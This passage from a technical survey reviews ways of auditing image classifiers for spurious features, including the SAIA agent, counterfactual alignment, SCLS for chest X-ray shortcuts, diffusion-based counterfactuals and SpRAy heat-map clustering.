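When SAIA starts again, it is told that the failed description came from "a fellow scientist", which may make the description easier to reject. SAIA runs up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four. If no description passes, it returns the one that best matched the classifier's behaviour. Ten rounds cost about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes.

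### The teddy bear detector

In one example, SAIA investigated a classifier that detects teddy bears. After testing several hypotheses, it concluded that the classifier relied on educational settings. The second stage then generated images of teddy bears in educational settings and elsewhere, but the scores did not match the prediction. The highest scores went to images of a child interacting with the bear. SAIA narrowed its description from "educational settings" to "child interaction" and used the new description to guide further experiments.

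The first description was a reasonable mistake because classrooms often contain children, and an auditor who looked only at the highest-scoring photographs could easily make it too. The generated images exposed the mistake because some showed classrooms without children or children outside classrooms, such as (to invent an example) a bear on a shelf in an empty classroom. If the image generator had put a child in every classroom and nowhere else, the groups would have separated and SAIA would have accepted the wrong description.

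The description "child interaction" could pass the test and still be too narrow. The high group would show children playing with bears, and the low group would show bears without children. A classifier that responds to any child, even one ignoring the bear, would separate these groups just as well, and so might one that responds to any person. To distinguish these possibilities, the low group would need near misses, such as a child looking away from the bear or an adult holding it.

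Drawing errors in the low group can also count in a description's favour. If the generator fails to draw a recognisable teddy bear, the classifier gives the image a low score, as predicted, but for the wrong reason.

### A benchmark with known answers

Nobody knows the right description of an ordinary classifier in advance, so Li and colleagues built 130 detectors, each with a reliance they had chosen. Of the 18 kinds of reliance, five are on colour, two on material, six on setting, one on the state of the object (such as a flying kite), and four on the age or gender of a person in the picture.

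Each detector combines existing models. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text prompt, looks for the target object. If the object is missing, the detector returns a low random score. If it is present, a second model checks for the chosen feature. SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, checks for colours, materials, settings and states by comparing the image with a phrase such as "a red bus". A classifier trained on FairFace checks for age and gender. If the feature is present, the detector returns Grounding DINO's score unchanged. If it is absent, the detector lowers the score by an amount that depends on a number α between 0 and 1.

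The paper is inconsistent about what α does. It describes α as a factor that multiplies the score, which would make a high α a mild discount, but it also states that a higher α means a stronger reliance. The appendix mostly supports the second reading, since accuracy falls slightly for α up to 0.3 and collapses above 0.5. But the same list describes α = 1 as no discount. The formula that fits most of the text is

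score without the feature = (1 − α) × original score

With α = 0.9, an original score of 0.60 would fall to 0.06, because it is multiplied by 1 − α. If it were multiplied by α instead, it would fall only to 0.54. At α = 0.5, the other value in the experiments, both calculations give 0.30. SAIA's descriptions predicted the scores better at 0.9 than at 0.5, which makes sense only if α = 0.9 means stronger reliance than α = 0.5.

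Thirty of the detectors rely on an attribute that reverses a stereotype. For example, one apron detector responds more strongly to aprons worn by men, while its counterpart responds more strongly to aprons worn by women. These detectors test whether SAIA's conclusions come from its experiments or from common associations.

### What SAIA found

Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three alternatives: a MILAN-style description of the top images, a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model as SAIA, and the best of ten such agents. They scored each description by how often it correctly predicted whether a generated image would score high or low. SAIA's average accuracy rose over the rounds and ended above all three alternatives at both strengths of reliance.

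This measure resembles the test that SAIA must pass before it stops, so SAIA has an advantage over a method that doesn't use such a test. The best-of-ten comparison partly offsets this advantage, because Li and colleagues chose the best attempt by the same measure. SAIA still did better, which suggests that revising a description helps more than making ten independent attempts.

Li and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge which of two descriptions was closer to the true one. At α = 0.9, it preferred SAIA's in 59%, 60% and 62% of comparisons with the three alternatives, where 50% would mean no preference. This advantage is modest and doesn't show how often SAIA was right. A 60% preference could mean that SAIA's description was better in 60% of comparisons and worse in 40%, or that it was better in 20% and equally good in the other 80%, with the judge guessing on ties.

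SAIA's descriptions were less predictive for the detectors with reversed stereotypes than for those with familiar associations, though both sets of descriptions improved over the rounds. Li and colleagues think the language model's learned associations limit which hypotheses it generates and may introduce confirmation bias. The image generator could also contribute to the gap, because it almost always produces a man when prompted for a person wearing a tie.

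Another ten detectors each relied on two features. Five gave a full score only when both features were present, as in a wooden bench on a beach. The other five needed only one. The table shows how many detectors in each group fell into each category.

| Detector needs | Agent | Neither feature found | One found | Both found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | MAIA-style | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Both features | SAIA | 0 | 1 | 4 |
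| Either feature | MAIA-style | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Either feature | SAIA | 3 | 1 | 1 |

When both features are necessary, SAIA's advantage is large enough to notice even with five detectors. Li and colleagues attribute this advantage to the low group, which for a two-part description can include images with only one of the features. For example, if the bench detector gives a low score to a metal bench on a beach, the beach alone is not enough for a high score.

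SAIA succeeded in only one of the five cases where either of two features was enough, which is hardly different from none. Li and colleagues suggest that it stops once it has found one feature, but this can explain only one of the four failures, because SAIA found neither feature in the other three. For a detector that accepted either wooden benches or benches on a beach, SAIA reported a preference for "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Such benches are often wooden, so the description may have predicted the scores fairly well without identifying either feature.

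The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms. Every detector in it has a reliance, so the results do not show how often SAIA would report one in a detector that had none. SAIA's instructions make false alarms a real risk, because they tell it to reveal biases and to end by describing one. They also suggest looking at contexts and demographics, and give a preference for white dogs and one for surfboards on a beach as sample answers. The benchmark's reliances include both white objects and beach settings. SAIA therefore starts with hints about what kind of answer to look for, which an auditor of an unfamiliar classifier may not have.

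### Ordinary models and real photographs

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on CLIP and on YOLOv8, an object detector. SAIA reported that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classrooms and scientists by traditional laboratories, and that YOLOv8 detects pedestrians more strongly when there is a crosswalk. Li and colleagues then checked these findings on real photographs, rather than generated images, with and without each feature. The table gives the average scores.

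| Model and object | Generated images, with / without | Real photographs, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All five differences have the same direction in real photographs as in generated images, which Li and colleagues take as strong support. But their sizes changed a lot, from 0.06 to 0.01 for wine glasses and from 0.03 to 0.15 for bikers. Real photographs with and without a crosswalk also differ in other ways. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk may be further from the camera or partly hidden, and either would lower the score. The photographs confirm an association, but the evidence for an effect comes mainly from the generated and edited images.

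### When the image generator is wrong

Li and colleagues acknowledge that biases in image generators affect any agent that relies on them. They say self-reflection helps SAIA notice and work around the resulting errors, and they ran two tests of this claim.

In the first, they replaced SAIA's prompt with an empty one in half of its calls to the image generator, which then drew something unrelated. SAIA noticed the problem in 80% of the affected trials and either ignored the images or changed its approach. For example, it could edit a real photograph instead of generating a new picture. This is encouraging, but an unrelated picture is an easy error to spot. If the generator added a child to every picture of a classroom, the error would be much harder to recognise.

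The second test planted a bias of that subtler kind. The detector responded to ties worn by men. Whenever SAIA's prompt contained "a person", Li and colleagues changed it to "a man" in a set share of cases and to "a woman" in the rest, varying the share of men from 0% to 100% across settings. SAIA found the correct reliance at every setting but needed more rounds when the generator favoured men. If nearly everyone in the pictures is a man, gender hardly varies, so the pictures give SAIA little evidence that the detector depends on it.

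The test covered only one detector. The generator could still draw "a woman" when prompted, so SAIA could correct the bias once it tested gender. Changing the prompt would not help with a feature that the generator couldn't draw, or one that it added to every picture regardless of the prompt.

### Shared tools and features without names

SAIA's self-evaluation is only partly independent of its search, because the two use similar kinds of model. According to the main text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs the search and writes the test prompts, but the appendix names OpenAI's GPT-4o as the writer. The image generator is also given as Flux in the main text and DALL-E 3 in the appendix. Even if some of the models differ, they probably learned from similar images and captions and may share associations, such as linking children with classrooms. A shared error could therefore lead the search to a wrong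 description and the self-evaluation to confirm it.

When Rott Shaham and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3 as MAIA's image generator, MAIA's descriptions scored higher on two of the three networks. They concluded that better tools make a better agent. But DALL-E 3 also generated the images used to test the descriptions, so some of the gain may have come from using the same generator in both MAIA's experiments and the evaluation.

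De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026), in *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*, tested descriptions without generating images. Their method is not an agent, and it targets an anomaly detector, which scores how much a photograph differs from normal examples. A VLM described the detector's internal features and labelled each as indicating a real defect, distracting or uncertain. The researchers then amplified the defect features and switched off the distracting ones.

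Switching off the features labelled as distractions raised the average AUROC across 40 image categories from 0.872 to 0.886. Switching off randomly chosen features lowered it to 0.855, so the labels contained useful information. But the experiment used only the labels, not the descriptions, so a feature labelled as a distraction could have a completely wrong description and still be worth switching off.

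Agents have a more basic problem with features that are hard to put into words. MAIA and SAIA can see such a feature in the retrieved photographs, and it can affect the scores. But both agents generate and edit images by written instruction, so they cannot deliberately add or remove a feature they cannot describe. If a classifier responded to a particular grain in the image, an agent might describe the feature as "old photograph" or "rough surface", much as DEXTER can mistake a texture for an object that usually has it.

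The benchmark cannot show how often this happens, because it covers only reliance on features that have names. SigLIP needs a phrase for each feature it checks, and the FairFace classifier supplies fixed labels for age and gender. Rott Shaham and colleagues faced the same restriction when they built 85 artificial neurons from text-guided detectors to test MAIA. Human judges preferred MAIA's descriptions of these neurons to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons and rated them about as highly as those of human researchers. But Rott Shaham and colleagues note that their artificial neurons cannot imitate neurons that detect edges or respond to the radial pattern shared by flower petals and bicycle wheels. Trained networks contain neurons of both kinds, so success on the artificial ones may overstate how well an agent would do on a real classifier.

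## Measuring feature use with counterfactual images

An audit can calculate image edits from the target classifier itself, whereas MAIA and SAIA edit images by written instruction. Cohen and colleagues propose counterfactual alignment, which alters an image to lower the target classifier's score, then runs the altered image through other classifiers to see whether their scores change too. The calculation requires the target classifier's gradients, but no text or access to its training data.

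### How counterfactual alignment works

The simplest way to lower a classifier's score is to adjust every pixel slightly in whichever direction lowers it. This usually produces an adversarial example, an image that looks almost the same to a person but gets a different label. When Cohen and colleagues tried a pixel-based method on a smile classifier, the method covered the face in small swirls. The smiling score changed, but the image did not show which features the classifier uses to detect a smile.

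Their own method changes the image through an autoencoder, which consists of two networks. An encoder turns the image into a list of numbers called a latent code, and a decoder turns the code back into an image. If the autoencoder learned from photographs of faces, a small change to the code usually produces another plausible face. The procedure for finding the change is called latent shift:

1. The encoder turns the image into a code z, and the decoder reconstructs the image as D(z).
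2. The target classifier f scores the reconstruction, and the method calculates the gradient, meaning how each number in the code affects this score.
3. The method moves the code against the gradient by a step of size λ:

z′ = z − λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z

4. It increases λ until the score has dropped by 0.6 or starts to rise again. Cohen and colleagues chose 0.6 because a score that only just crosses 0.5 does not always give a clear picture.
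5. The decoder turns the new code into the counterfactual image D(z′).

A second classifier g, the comparison classifier, then scores both pictures. The relative change is its change in score divided by the target classifier's:

relative change = [g(D(z′)) − g(D(z))] ÷ [f(D(z′)) − f(D(z))]

In an example with invented scores, the target classifier detects waterbirds and the comparison classifier detects water. Editing the image lowers the waterbird score from 0.90 to 0.30 and the water score from 0.70 to 0.49. The relative change is −0.21 ÷ −0.60 = 0.35. A value near 0 means the edit hardly affected the comparison classifier, and a negative value means its score rose as the target's fell.

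Cohen and colleagues preferred the relative change to a correlation because a correlation does not reflect the size of the change. If the water score fell steadily from 0.700 to 0.694 while the waterbird score fell by 0.60, the correlation would be almost perfect but the relative change would be only 0.01.

### Testing the measure with a planted bias

Most of the experiments use 40 classifiers for the facial attributes in CelebA, with an autoencoder that learned from faces. To check that the measure can detect a known bias, Cohen and colleagues added 30% of the arched-eyebrows score to the smiling score:

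biased score = smiling score + 0.3 × arched-eyebrows score

In their example image, the relative change between the plain smiling classifier and the eyebrow classifier was 0.01. It was 0.97 with the biased classifier as the target, and the eyebrows visibly changed in the counterfactual image.

Relative change measures how far the comparison classifier's score moves for each point that the target's score moves, so it depends on the comparison classifier's sensitivity as well as on the target. A relative change of 0.97 for eyebrows therefore does not mean that they account for 97% of the biased score. The eyebrow score fell by 0.97 points for every point that the biased score fell, but the biased score's formula gives eyebrows a weight of only 0.3, so they contributed about 0.29 of each point and the smile contributed the other 0.71. Relative change can also exceed 1. When Cohen and colleagues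 lowered the lipstick score, the heavy-makeup score fell by 1.26 times as much on average.

The test shows that the measure can work under good conditions. The eyebrow classifier that created the bias also measured it, so it was certain to respond to the right feature, and the autoencoder could redraw eyebrows. An auditor of an unfamiliar classifier cannot assume that either condition holds.

### Features that go together but are not used together

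Cohen and colleagues used relative change, averaged over 400 images per class, to distinguish shared features from mere correlation. Relative change was low for "male" and "big nose" although the two are strongly correlated, and high for "pointy nose" and "smiling" although they are only weakly correlated.

This is a problem for descriptions that rely on correlations. If a VLM captioned the images with the highest "big nose" scores, its captions would probably mention men, because most of them would show men. The captions would be accurate, but an auditor might wrongly conclude that the classifier uses other signs of gender, such as a beard. The auditor would also find little in the captions for the "pointy nose" classifier to suggest that it responds to smiles.

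The contrast is less clear-cut when the pairs are examined in both directions. An appendix gives these values for a held-out set of images:

| Score that the edit lowers | Comparison classifier | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Big nose | Male | 0.00 |
| Male | Big nose | 0.24 |
| Pointy nose | Smiling | 0.29 |
| Smiling | Pointy nose | 0.02 |

Lowering the "male" score affected "big nose" almost as much as lowering "pointy nose" affected "smiling". This suggests that the "big nose" classifier does not use gender, but it doesn't show that the "male" classifier ignores noses.

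Some asymmetry is built into the formula. Suppose both scores are weighted sums of the latent code, with weights u for the target and v for the comparison classifier. A step against the gradient changes the target's score by −λ(u · u) and the comparison score by −λ(v · u), so

relative change = (v · u) ÷ (u · u)

Swapping the classifiers changes only the denominator of the relative change. Suppose the code has one number for the nose and one for the mouth. "Pointy nose" has weights of 2 and 1, and "smiling" has weights of 0 and 4. The overlap between the two sets of weights is 4 whichever classifier the edit targets. The relative change is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 when the edit lowers "pointy nose", and 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25 when it lowers "smiling".

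The 0.00 for "male" may also result from measuring probabilities instead of raw scores. Real classifiers usually convert their raw scores into probabilities, which barely change when a classifier is very confident. A raw score that falls from 8 to 5 lowers the probability only from 0.9997 to 0.993. In the appendix, lowering nine of the other 12 attributes changed the "male" score by at most 0.01 in either direction, in relative terms. One of the nine was heavy makeup, which one would expect to matter. If the "male" classifier is nearly certain about most faces, its probability could barely change even if the classifier does respond to these attributes. Comparing raw scores would show whether it does.

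All 40 face classifiers also share every layer except the last. An edit that changes the shared activations can therefore change several scores at once, including scores that would not change together if each classifier were a separate network.

Averages can hide differences between images. In two examples for "pointy nose", the edit lowered the "smiling" score for one face but not for the other. Cohen and colleagues see this as a reason to use the measure to search for individual images that show an unexpected relationship.

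### Comparing training methods on Waterbirds

A second set of experiments tested whether relative change falls when a training method reduces reliance on a spurious feature. For Waterbirds, Cohen and colleagues trained two comparison classifiers, one for water and one for land, and averaged the results over 4,097 test images. They compared ordinary training with GroupDRO and with Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a classifier, then trains again with more weight on the training images the first round got wrong. The last column is the AUC (also called AUROC) on images whose backgrounds don't match the birds.

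| Training method | Relative change with water | Relative change with land | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.35 | −0.36 | 0.69 |
| GroupDRO | 0.25 | −0.22 | 0.92 |
| JTT | 0.42 | −0.43 | 0.65 |

The signs make sense because lowering the waterbird score tends to make a picture look less like water and more like land, at least to these two classifiers. The classifier with the smallest relative changes also does best when the background is misleading, and the one with the largest does worst. The abstract lists JTT among the methods for which the measure detects a reduction, but here the measure increased with JTT. The lower AUC suggests that JTT did make this classifier worse, so the increase was a useful warning. Three classifiers are too few to show how reliable such warnings are.

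The relative change with "water" for GroupDRO is still about 70% of that for ordinary training, despite GroupDRO's much higher AUC. The GroupDRO classifier may still use the background to some extent. Another possible cause is the water classifier, which Cohen and colleagues trained on images from Waterbirds. If those images had the usual pairing of birds and backgrounds, the water classifier may have learned to use the bird as a clue to the background. A classifier that used only the bird would then have a positive relative change with "water".

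The results for blond hair in CelebA also show that the size of the relative change is hard to interpret. With ordinary training, the relative change with "male" was −0.052, so a drop of 0.6 in the blond score would raise the "male" score by only about 0.03. Yet Sagawa and colleagues found low worst-group accuracy for ordinary training on this task, which suggests a strong dependence on gender. GroupDRO moved the relative change to 0.025 and raised the AUC from 0.91 to 0.95. The direction of the change is informative, but an auditor who saw only the value of −0.052 might have dismissed the bias as negligible.

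Cohen and colleagues also tried to remove biases by minimising relative change. They added a multiple of the "big nose" score to each of 12 other face classifiers and adjusted the multiple until the relative change with "big nose" was as close to zero as possible. This worked for ten of the 12. But the correction made the "pointy nose" classifier depend more on "high cheekbones", raising that relative change from 0.28 to 0.69.

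### When the measure gives the wrong answer

The autoencoder limits which features the method can find. If the decoder cannot draw a feature, no change to the latent code will add or remove it, and the classifier will appear not to use it. Cohen and colleagues had this problem with Waterbirds, where their autoencoder had difficulty altering features. They attribute the difficulty to the autoencoder having been trained on a broad collection of photographs.

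The main advantage of a language-free method like counterfactual alignment is that it could in principle detect a dependence on film grain without anyone describing it. This advantage is weaker if the encoder discards the grain, because the method then starts from a reconstruction that lacks it. A simple check is to compare the classifier's scores for the original image and the reconstruction. A large difference would mean that the autoencoder has lost something the classifier responds to.

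The autoencoder can also change too much of the image. If most smiling faces in its training data have raised cheeks, an edit that reduces a smile may also lower the cheeks. The output of a classifier for high cheekbones would then change, even if the smiling classifier uses only the mouth. A change in the comparison classifier's output may therefore come from the decoder rather than from the features the smiling classifier uses.

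Cohen and colleagues describe two ways the comparison classifier can mislead. Suppose a cow classifier and a chicken classifier both lower their scores whenever they detect a beach. If the counterfactual image for the cow classifier replaces a farm with a beach, both scores will fall. The relative change correctly indicates that the classifiers share a feature, but it does not show that the cow classifier responds to chickens.

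The opposite error occurs if the comparison classifier does not detect the concept it is named after. Suppose the cow classifier responds only to beaches, while a badly trained "beach" classifier responds only to cows. Changing the beach alters the cow score but not the "beach" score, so the relative change is zero even though the cow classifier depends entirely on the beach. Cohen and colleagues suggest using several comparison classifiers for the same concept, each trained on a different dataset. This helps unless the datasets share a bias.

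The formula is also unreliable when the target's score changes only slightly, because it divides by that change. If the target's score falls by 0.02 and the comparison classifier's score falls by 0.01 for unrelated reasons, the relative change is 0.5. The bias-removal experiment therefore used only images on which the target's score could fall by more than 0.6. But those images may not be typical, and the excluded ones may include cases where the autoencoder could not alter the relevant feature.

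### A score for medical shortcuts

Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, developed a similar measure for a shortcut that the auditor already suspects. It uses a detector d, trained to recognise the suspected feature, and compares the detector's outputs for the original image x and the counterfactual image x′:

SCLS = |d(x) − d(x′)|

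SCLS stands for Spurious Correlation Latching Score. If a chest X-ray shows a pacemaker and the detector's output falls from 0.95 to 0.15 in the counterfactual image (invented numbers), the SCLS is 0.80. Unlike relative change, the score has no sign and does not account for how much the target classifier's output changed.

To make the counterfactual images, Kumar and colleagues trained one network to turn X-rays of sick patients into healthy-looking ones and another to do the reverse. They rewarded the networks for producing images that the target classifier assigned to the new class, that resembled real X-rays of that class and that stayed close to the original. The second network also had to undo the first one's changes.

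One experiment added a black dot to the centre of most X-rays of patients with pneumonia and a minority of those of healthy people. Another used real medical devices, which appeared in 91% of the images of patients with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 9% of those of healthy people. The table shows the results for ordinary training and GroupDRO, and how well the detector could recognise the feature.

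| Suspected feature | SCLS, ordinary training | SCLS, GroupDRO | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black dot | 0.80 | 0.12 | 1.0 |
| Medical devices | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.82 |

The generator tended to remove the dot or device and leave the signs of disease when the classifier had ordinary training. It left the device and changed the expected parts of the lungs when the classifier was trained with GroupDRO. Standard measures of counterfactual quality, such as similarity to the original, gave almost the same results for both, so they would not have exposed the shortcut.

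Comparing training methods gives stronger evidence than a single score would. Healthy X-rays rarely show devices, so a generator that learns to draw healthy X-rays might remove a device even if the classifier doesn't use it. But the GroupDRO generator learned from the same X-rays and mostly left the devices in place, so the difference between the two scores must come largely from the classifiers.

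The results for devices are less certain than those for dots because the detector is less accurate. It learned from images in which devices and disease usually appear together, so it may respond partly to the disease. If so, a counterfactual image that correctly removes the disease would also change the detector's output, which could explain some of the 0.22 for GroupDRO.

### Diffusion models and flips that mean little

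Many newer methods use diffusion models as the image generator. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, present the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), which makes four additions to a basic gradient search:

- A diffusion model filters each change to keep the image realistic.
- The search follows the gradient of a smoothed copy of the target classifier, because the original's score can change erratically between very similar images.
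- After each step, the method restores the parts of the picture that have changed little.
- When it makes a second counterfactual image, it blocks the changes it made in the first, so that the second has to show a different feature.

The usual measure of validity is the flip rate, the percentage of images for which the edit changes the target classifier's label. A high flip rate can come from adversarial changes that a person would barely notice. To check for this, SCE's developers trained a second network to imitate the target classifier from a different random start. An edit that exploits a quirk of the first network's weights should not change the second network's label. The table compares SCE with DiME, an earlier diffusion method.

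| Task | Method | Flip rate | Share of flips that also fool the second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | DiME | 92.0% | 64.1% |
| Blond hair | SCE | 91.0% | 97.8% |
| Smiling, with a planted copyright tag | DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% |
| Smiling, with a planted copyright tag | SCE | 94.0% | 100% |
| Tumours in tissue images | DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% |
| Tumours in tissue images | SCE | 53.0% | 100% |

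In the copyright-tag task, DiME changed the label for almost 90% of images, but only about 11% of all its attempts also fooled the second network. SCE did much better on that task, but it found no counterfactual for almost half of the tissue images. Those failures don't show that the classifier is robust.

SCE's pairs of images can also expose a shortcut without a comparison classifier. For blond hair, one counterfactual image darkened the hair and the other changed features associated with gender. A person still had to look at the images to notice the shortcut.

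A later comparison by some of the same researchers suggests that the second network does not detect every misleading flip. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) found that SCE often changed the blond-hair label by adding masks and textures to faces. Such patterns can change the labels given by the target, its imitation and other networks, so the flip passes the test without showing a recognisable feature.

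They therefore give most weight to whether the counterfactual images help repair the classifier. They measure this by the gain, the share of errors on balanced test images that further training removes. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the gain is 5 ÷ 20 = 25%. On blond hair, 96.5% of SCE's attempts produced flips that passed the second-network test, compared with 58.9% for the new method, DiDAE. But DiDAE had the larger gain, averaging 35.5% over four runs, compared with 23.4% in SCE's single run. On simple synthetic images, SCE had the larger gain, 90.6% compared with 77.0%.

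Gain is a better test than the flip rate because it uses real labelled images that the generator did not produce. But it also depends on a "teacher" that decides which counterfactual images changed only a spurious feature. In these experiments, the teacher was a classifier trained on unbiased data, which an auditor would not normally have.

### When text steers the image generator

Some methods that use the classifier's gradient also give the image generator text. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses a heat map to select the region that matters most to the current label. Stable Diffusion then redraws that region from a text prompt for the new class, while the classifier's gradient adjusts the result. On three pairs of ImageNet classes, including Egyptian and Persian cats, the classifier gave the new label to 98–100%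 of the images. Each image took about 150 seconds.

It is unclear how much of this success reflects the classifier. Given text for a Persian cat, Stable Diffusion can draw long fur because Persian cats have it, whether or not the classifier uses fur. A classifier that recognised Persian cats by face shape might give the same picture that label. Running the method with the text but without the gradient would show how many labels change because of the text alone.

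*FiRe* (2026) makes a related distinction between methods that rely only on the target classifier and those that draw on other information through text guidance or extra supervision. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) goes further and builds a classifier into the generator through a layer of named concepts that a user can switch on and off. This makes the edits easier to understand, but it works only for features among those concepts.

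### Turning the measurements into words

Interpreting the result still requires words, even when the generator uses no text. A relative change of 0.35 means little until the reader knows that the comparison classifier is called "water", a name taken from the labels on its training images. Someone also has to choose the comparison classifiers. If none of them detects a feature, the method produces no number for it, just as a keyword method cannot return a word that is not on its list. An expert might still notice the feature in the counterfactual image.

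In an example from Cohen and colleagues, the GroupDRO classifier's counterfactual image of a mallard had smaller nostrils and brighter colours on the head than the original picture. They suggest that the classifier may associate large nostrils with seabirds, some of which have an enlarged salt gland at the base of the beak. No comparison classifier measured nostrils, so only a person looking closely could have noticed the change in them. But this is one image from an autoencoder that did poorly on birds, and the change may be an error in the autoencoder's output.

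DiDAE needs no comparison classifiers because it works with directions in CLIP's image space. In one experiment, it used a ready-made set of 6,144 directions to audit a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars. It selects the directions that best predict the classifier's scores. For each image, it moves the CLIP vector along one direction, to the limit of the range found in real images, and a diffusion model generates an image from the result. DiDAE counts a flip only if the target classifier's label changes and CLIP's image network shows a change along the intended direction.

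The counterfactual images showed that rail tracks and graffiti influence the freight-car classifier. Earlier research had reported graffiti as a spurious feature, but not tracks. An automatic method had named the directions, and the images showed that some names were misleading. The direction called "tracks" represented a view down a receding line, often with no train, and the classifier labelled these empty tracks "freight car". The directions called "bin" and "travelling" changed the body of the car.

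The image generator was again the weak point. In one test, the researchers planted a bias towards water jets in the fireboat class. Calculations in CLIP's space predicted that the water-jet direction would change 444 labels, but only 109 changed once the generator had drawn the images, and 92 passed both checks. For a direction named "hertfordshire", the number fell from 309 to 4. Many of the edits for "tracks" redrew the whole scene instead of just adding rails, so they don't show that the rails alone changed the label.

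## Grouping images, heat maps and expert inspection

Counterfactual methods need a generator that can draw the relevant feature. Other language-free audits group existing photographs by how the target classifier processed them, and people then inspect the groups. Nobody has to describe a feature first. In two medical studies that combine the approaches, a generator alters the images and doctors write down what changed.

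### Clustering heat maps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined heat maps for a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 labelled photographs. The classifier used Fisher vectors, an older alternative to deep neural networks. For some horse photographs, the heat map was strongest over a source tag in the lower left corner rather than over the horse. About a fifth of the collection's horse photographs have such a tag.

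The researchers then found that cutting the tag out of the images significantly lowered the "horse" score, and that pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly changed the output of a neural network fine-tuned on the same kind of data. Both classifiers had done well on the test set, so their accuracy did not reveal the shortcut.

Reading heat maps one at a time takes too long for a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to find what they call Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. It works as follows:

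1. For every image of a class, a method called layer-wise relevance propagation makes a heat map. It starts with the class score and passes it back through the classifier, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit whose share is 8, they receive 6 and 2. The values of all the pixels add up to the class score.
2. SpRAy shrinks the heat maps to the same small size.
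3. It measures how similar the maps are and groups them by spectral clustering.
4. It looks for signs that some groups are clearly separate from the others.
5. A person inspects those groups and decides what each one shows.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives one way to measure the similarity of two heat maps hᵢ and hⱼ:

similarity = exp(−|hᵢ − hⱼ|² ÷ 2σ²)

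Identical maps have a similarity of 1, and the value falls towards 0 as the maps diverge, at a rate set by σ. Spectral clustering then groups maps that are similar to each other and different from the rest, using a series of numbers called eigenvalues. If the maps formed four completely separate groups, the first four eigenvalues would be 0 and the fifth would be larger. Real groups overlap, so the jump that indicates the number of clusters is less clear. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which extends SpRAy to larger datasets, describes choosing this number as a critical decision.

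For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy produced four clusters of horse photographs. One showed a horse and rider, another showed hurdles and other riding equipment, and two showed the source tag, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape. The tag probably appears in two clusters because the method compares heat maps position by position, and the tag falls in a different place in each format. A cluster therefore represents a pattern of locations. Two unrelated features in the same corner could end up in one cluster, and a feature whose position varies between photographs could be spread over several.

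The researchers already knew about the tag when they ran SpRAy on the horses, so their result for aeroplanes is better evidence that the method can find something new. The neural network accepts only square images, so they had padded the photographs at the borders, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. SpRAy showed that the network was using this padding, which they had missed when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirms that the padding matters. But a different type of padding can change both the colour and the texture of the border, so the network might be responding to "blue", "smooth" or both.

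Heat maps can also form clusters because the photographs do. Lapuschkin and colleagues also clustered the raw images for comparison. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) likewise clusters both the brain scans and the heat maps. A cluster that appears only among the heat maps is more likely to come from the classifier.

### Can heat maps reveal a problem nobody suspects?

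The padding example is encouraging because nobody had suspected the padding. In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested more systematically whether explanations of a network would reveal a spurious signal to someone who did not know what to look for. They planted such signals in training data and produced networks that demonstrably relied on them. The explanations they tested were heat maps, scores for named concepts, and rankings of the training images that mattered most to a prediction.

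None of the three was effective when the signal was unknown, especially for a signal that was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heat maps could also suggest that a network relied on a spurious signal when it did not. An auditor who uses heat maps alone can therefore miss a real shortcut or report one that does not exist.

A heat map marks where the important pixels are but not which property of them matters. In the blur example, if the background is highlighted, an auditor will probably look for an object there and may never consider how sharp the background is. SpRAy's successes are consistent with this, because the tag and the padding each have a definite place and are easy to see once someone looks there. Collecting thousands of heat maps helps an auditor notice an unusual location but not recognise blur.

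Dammu and Shah (2023), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts*, cite these doubts and try to automate more of the search. For each class, they train a small second model to predict when the target classifier will make a mistake, and use it to make a heat map of the features typical of the class. If this map differs enough from an ordinary heat map, the method flags the image. The flagged images included rackets that the classifier recognised by the tennis court and trains that it recognised by the rails. Some images that the method retrieved as similar to the trains contained no visible train.

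The method flagged roughly 35–40% of the images in each test set, and many of the flags repeated the same few associations. People still have to confirm the flags, and Dammu and Shah leave it to future work to measure how many are correct. They also note that if a shortcut has no counterexamples in the data, the second model may treat it as typical of the class. The two heat maps would then match, and the method would miss the shortcut.

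### Clustering activations and image regions

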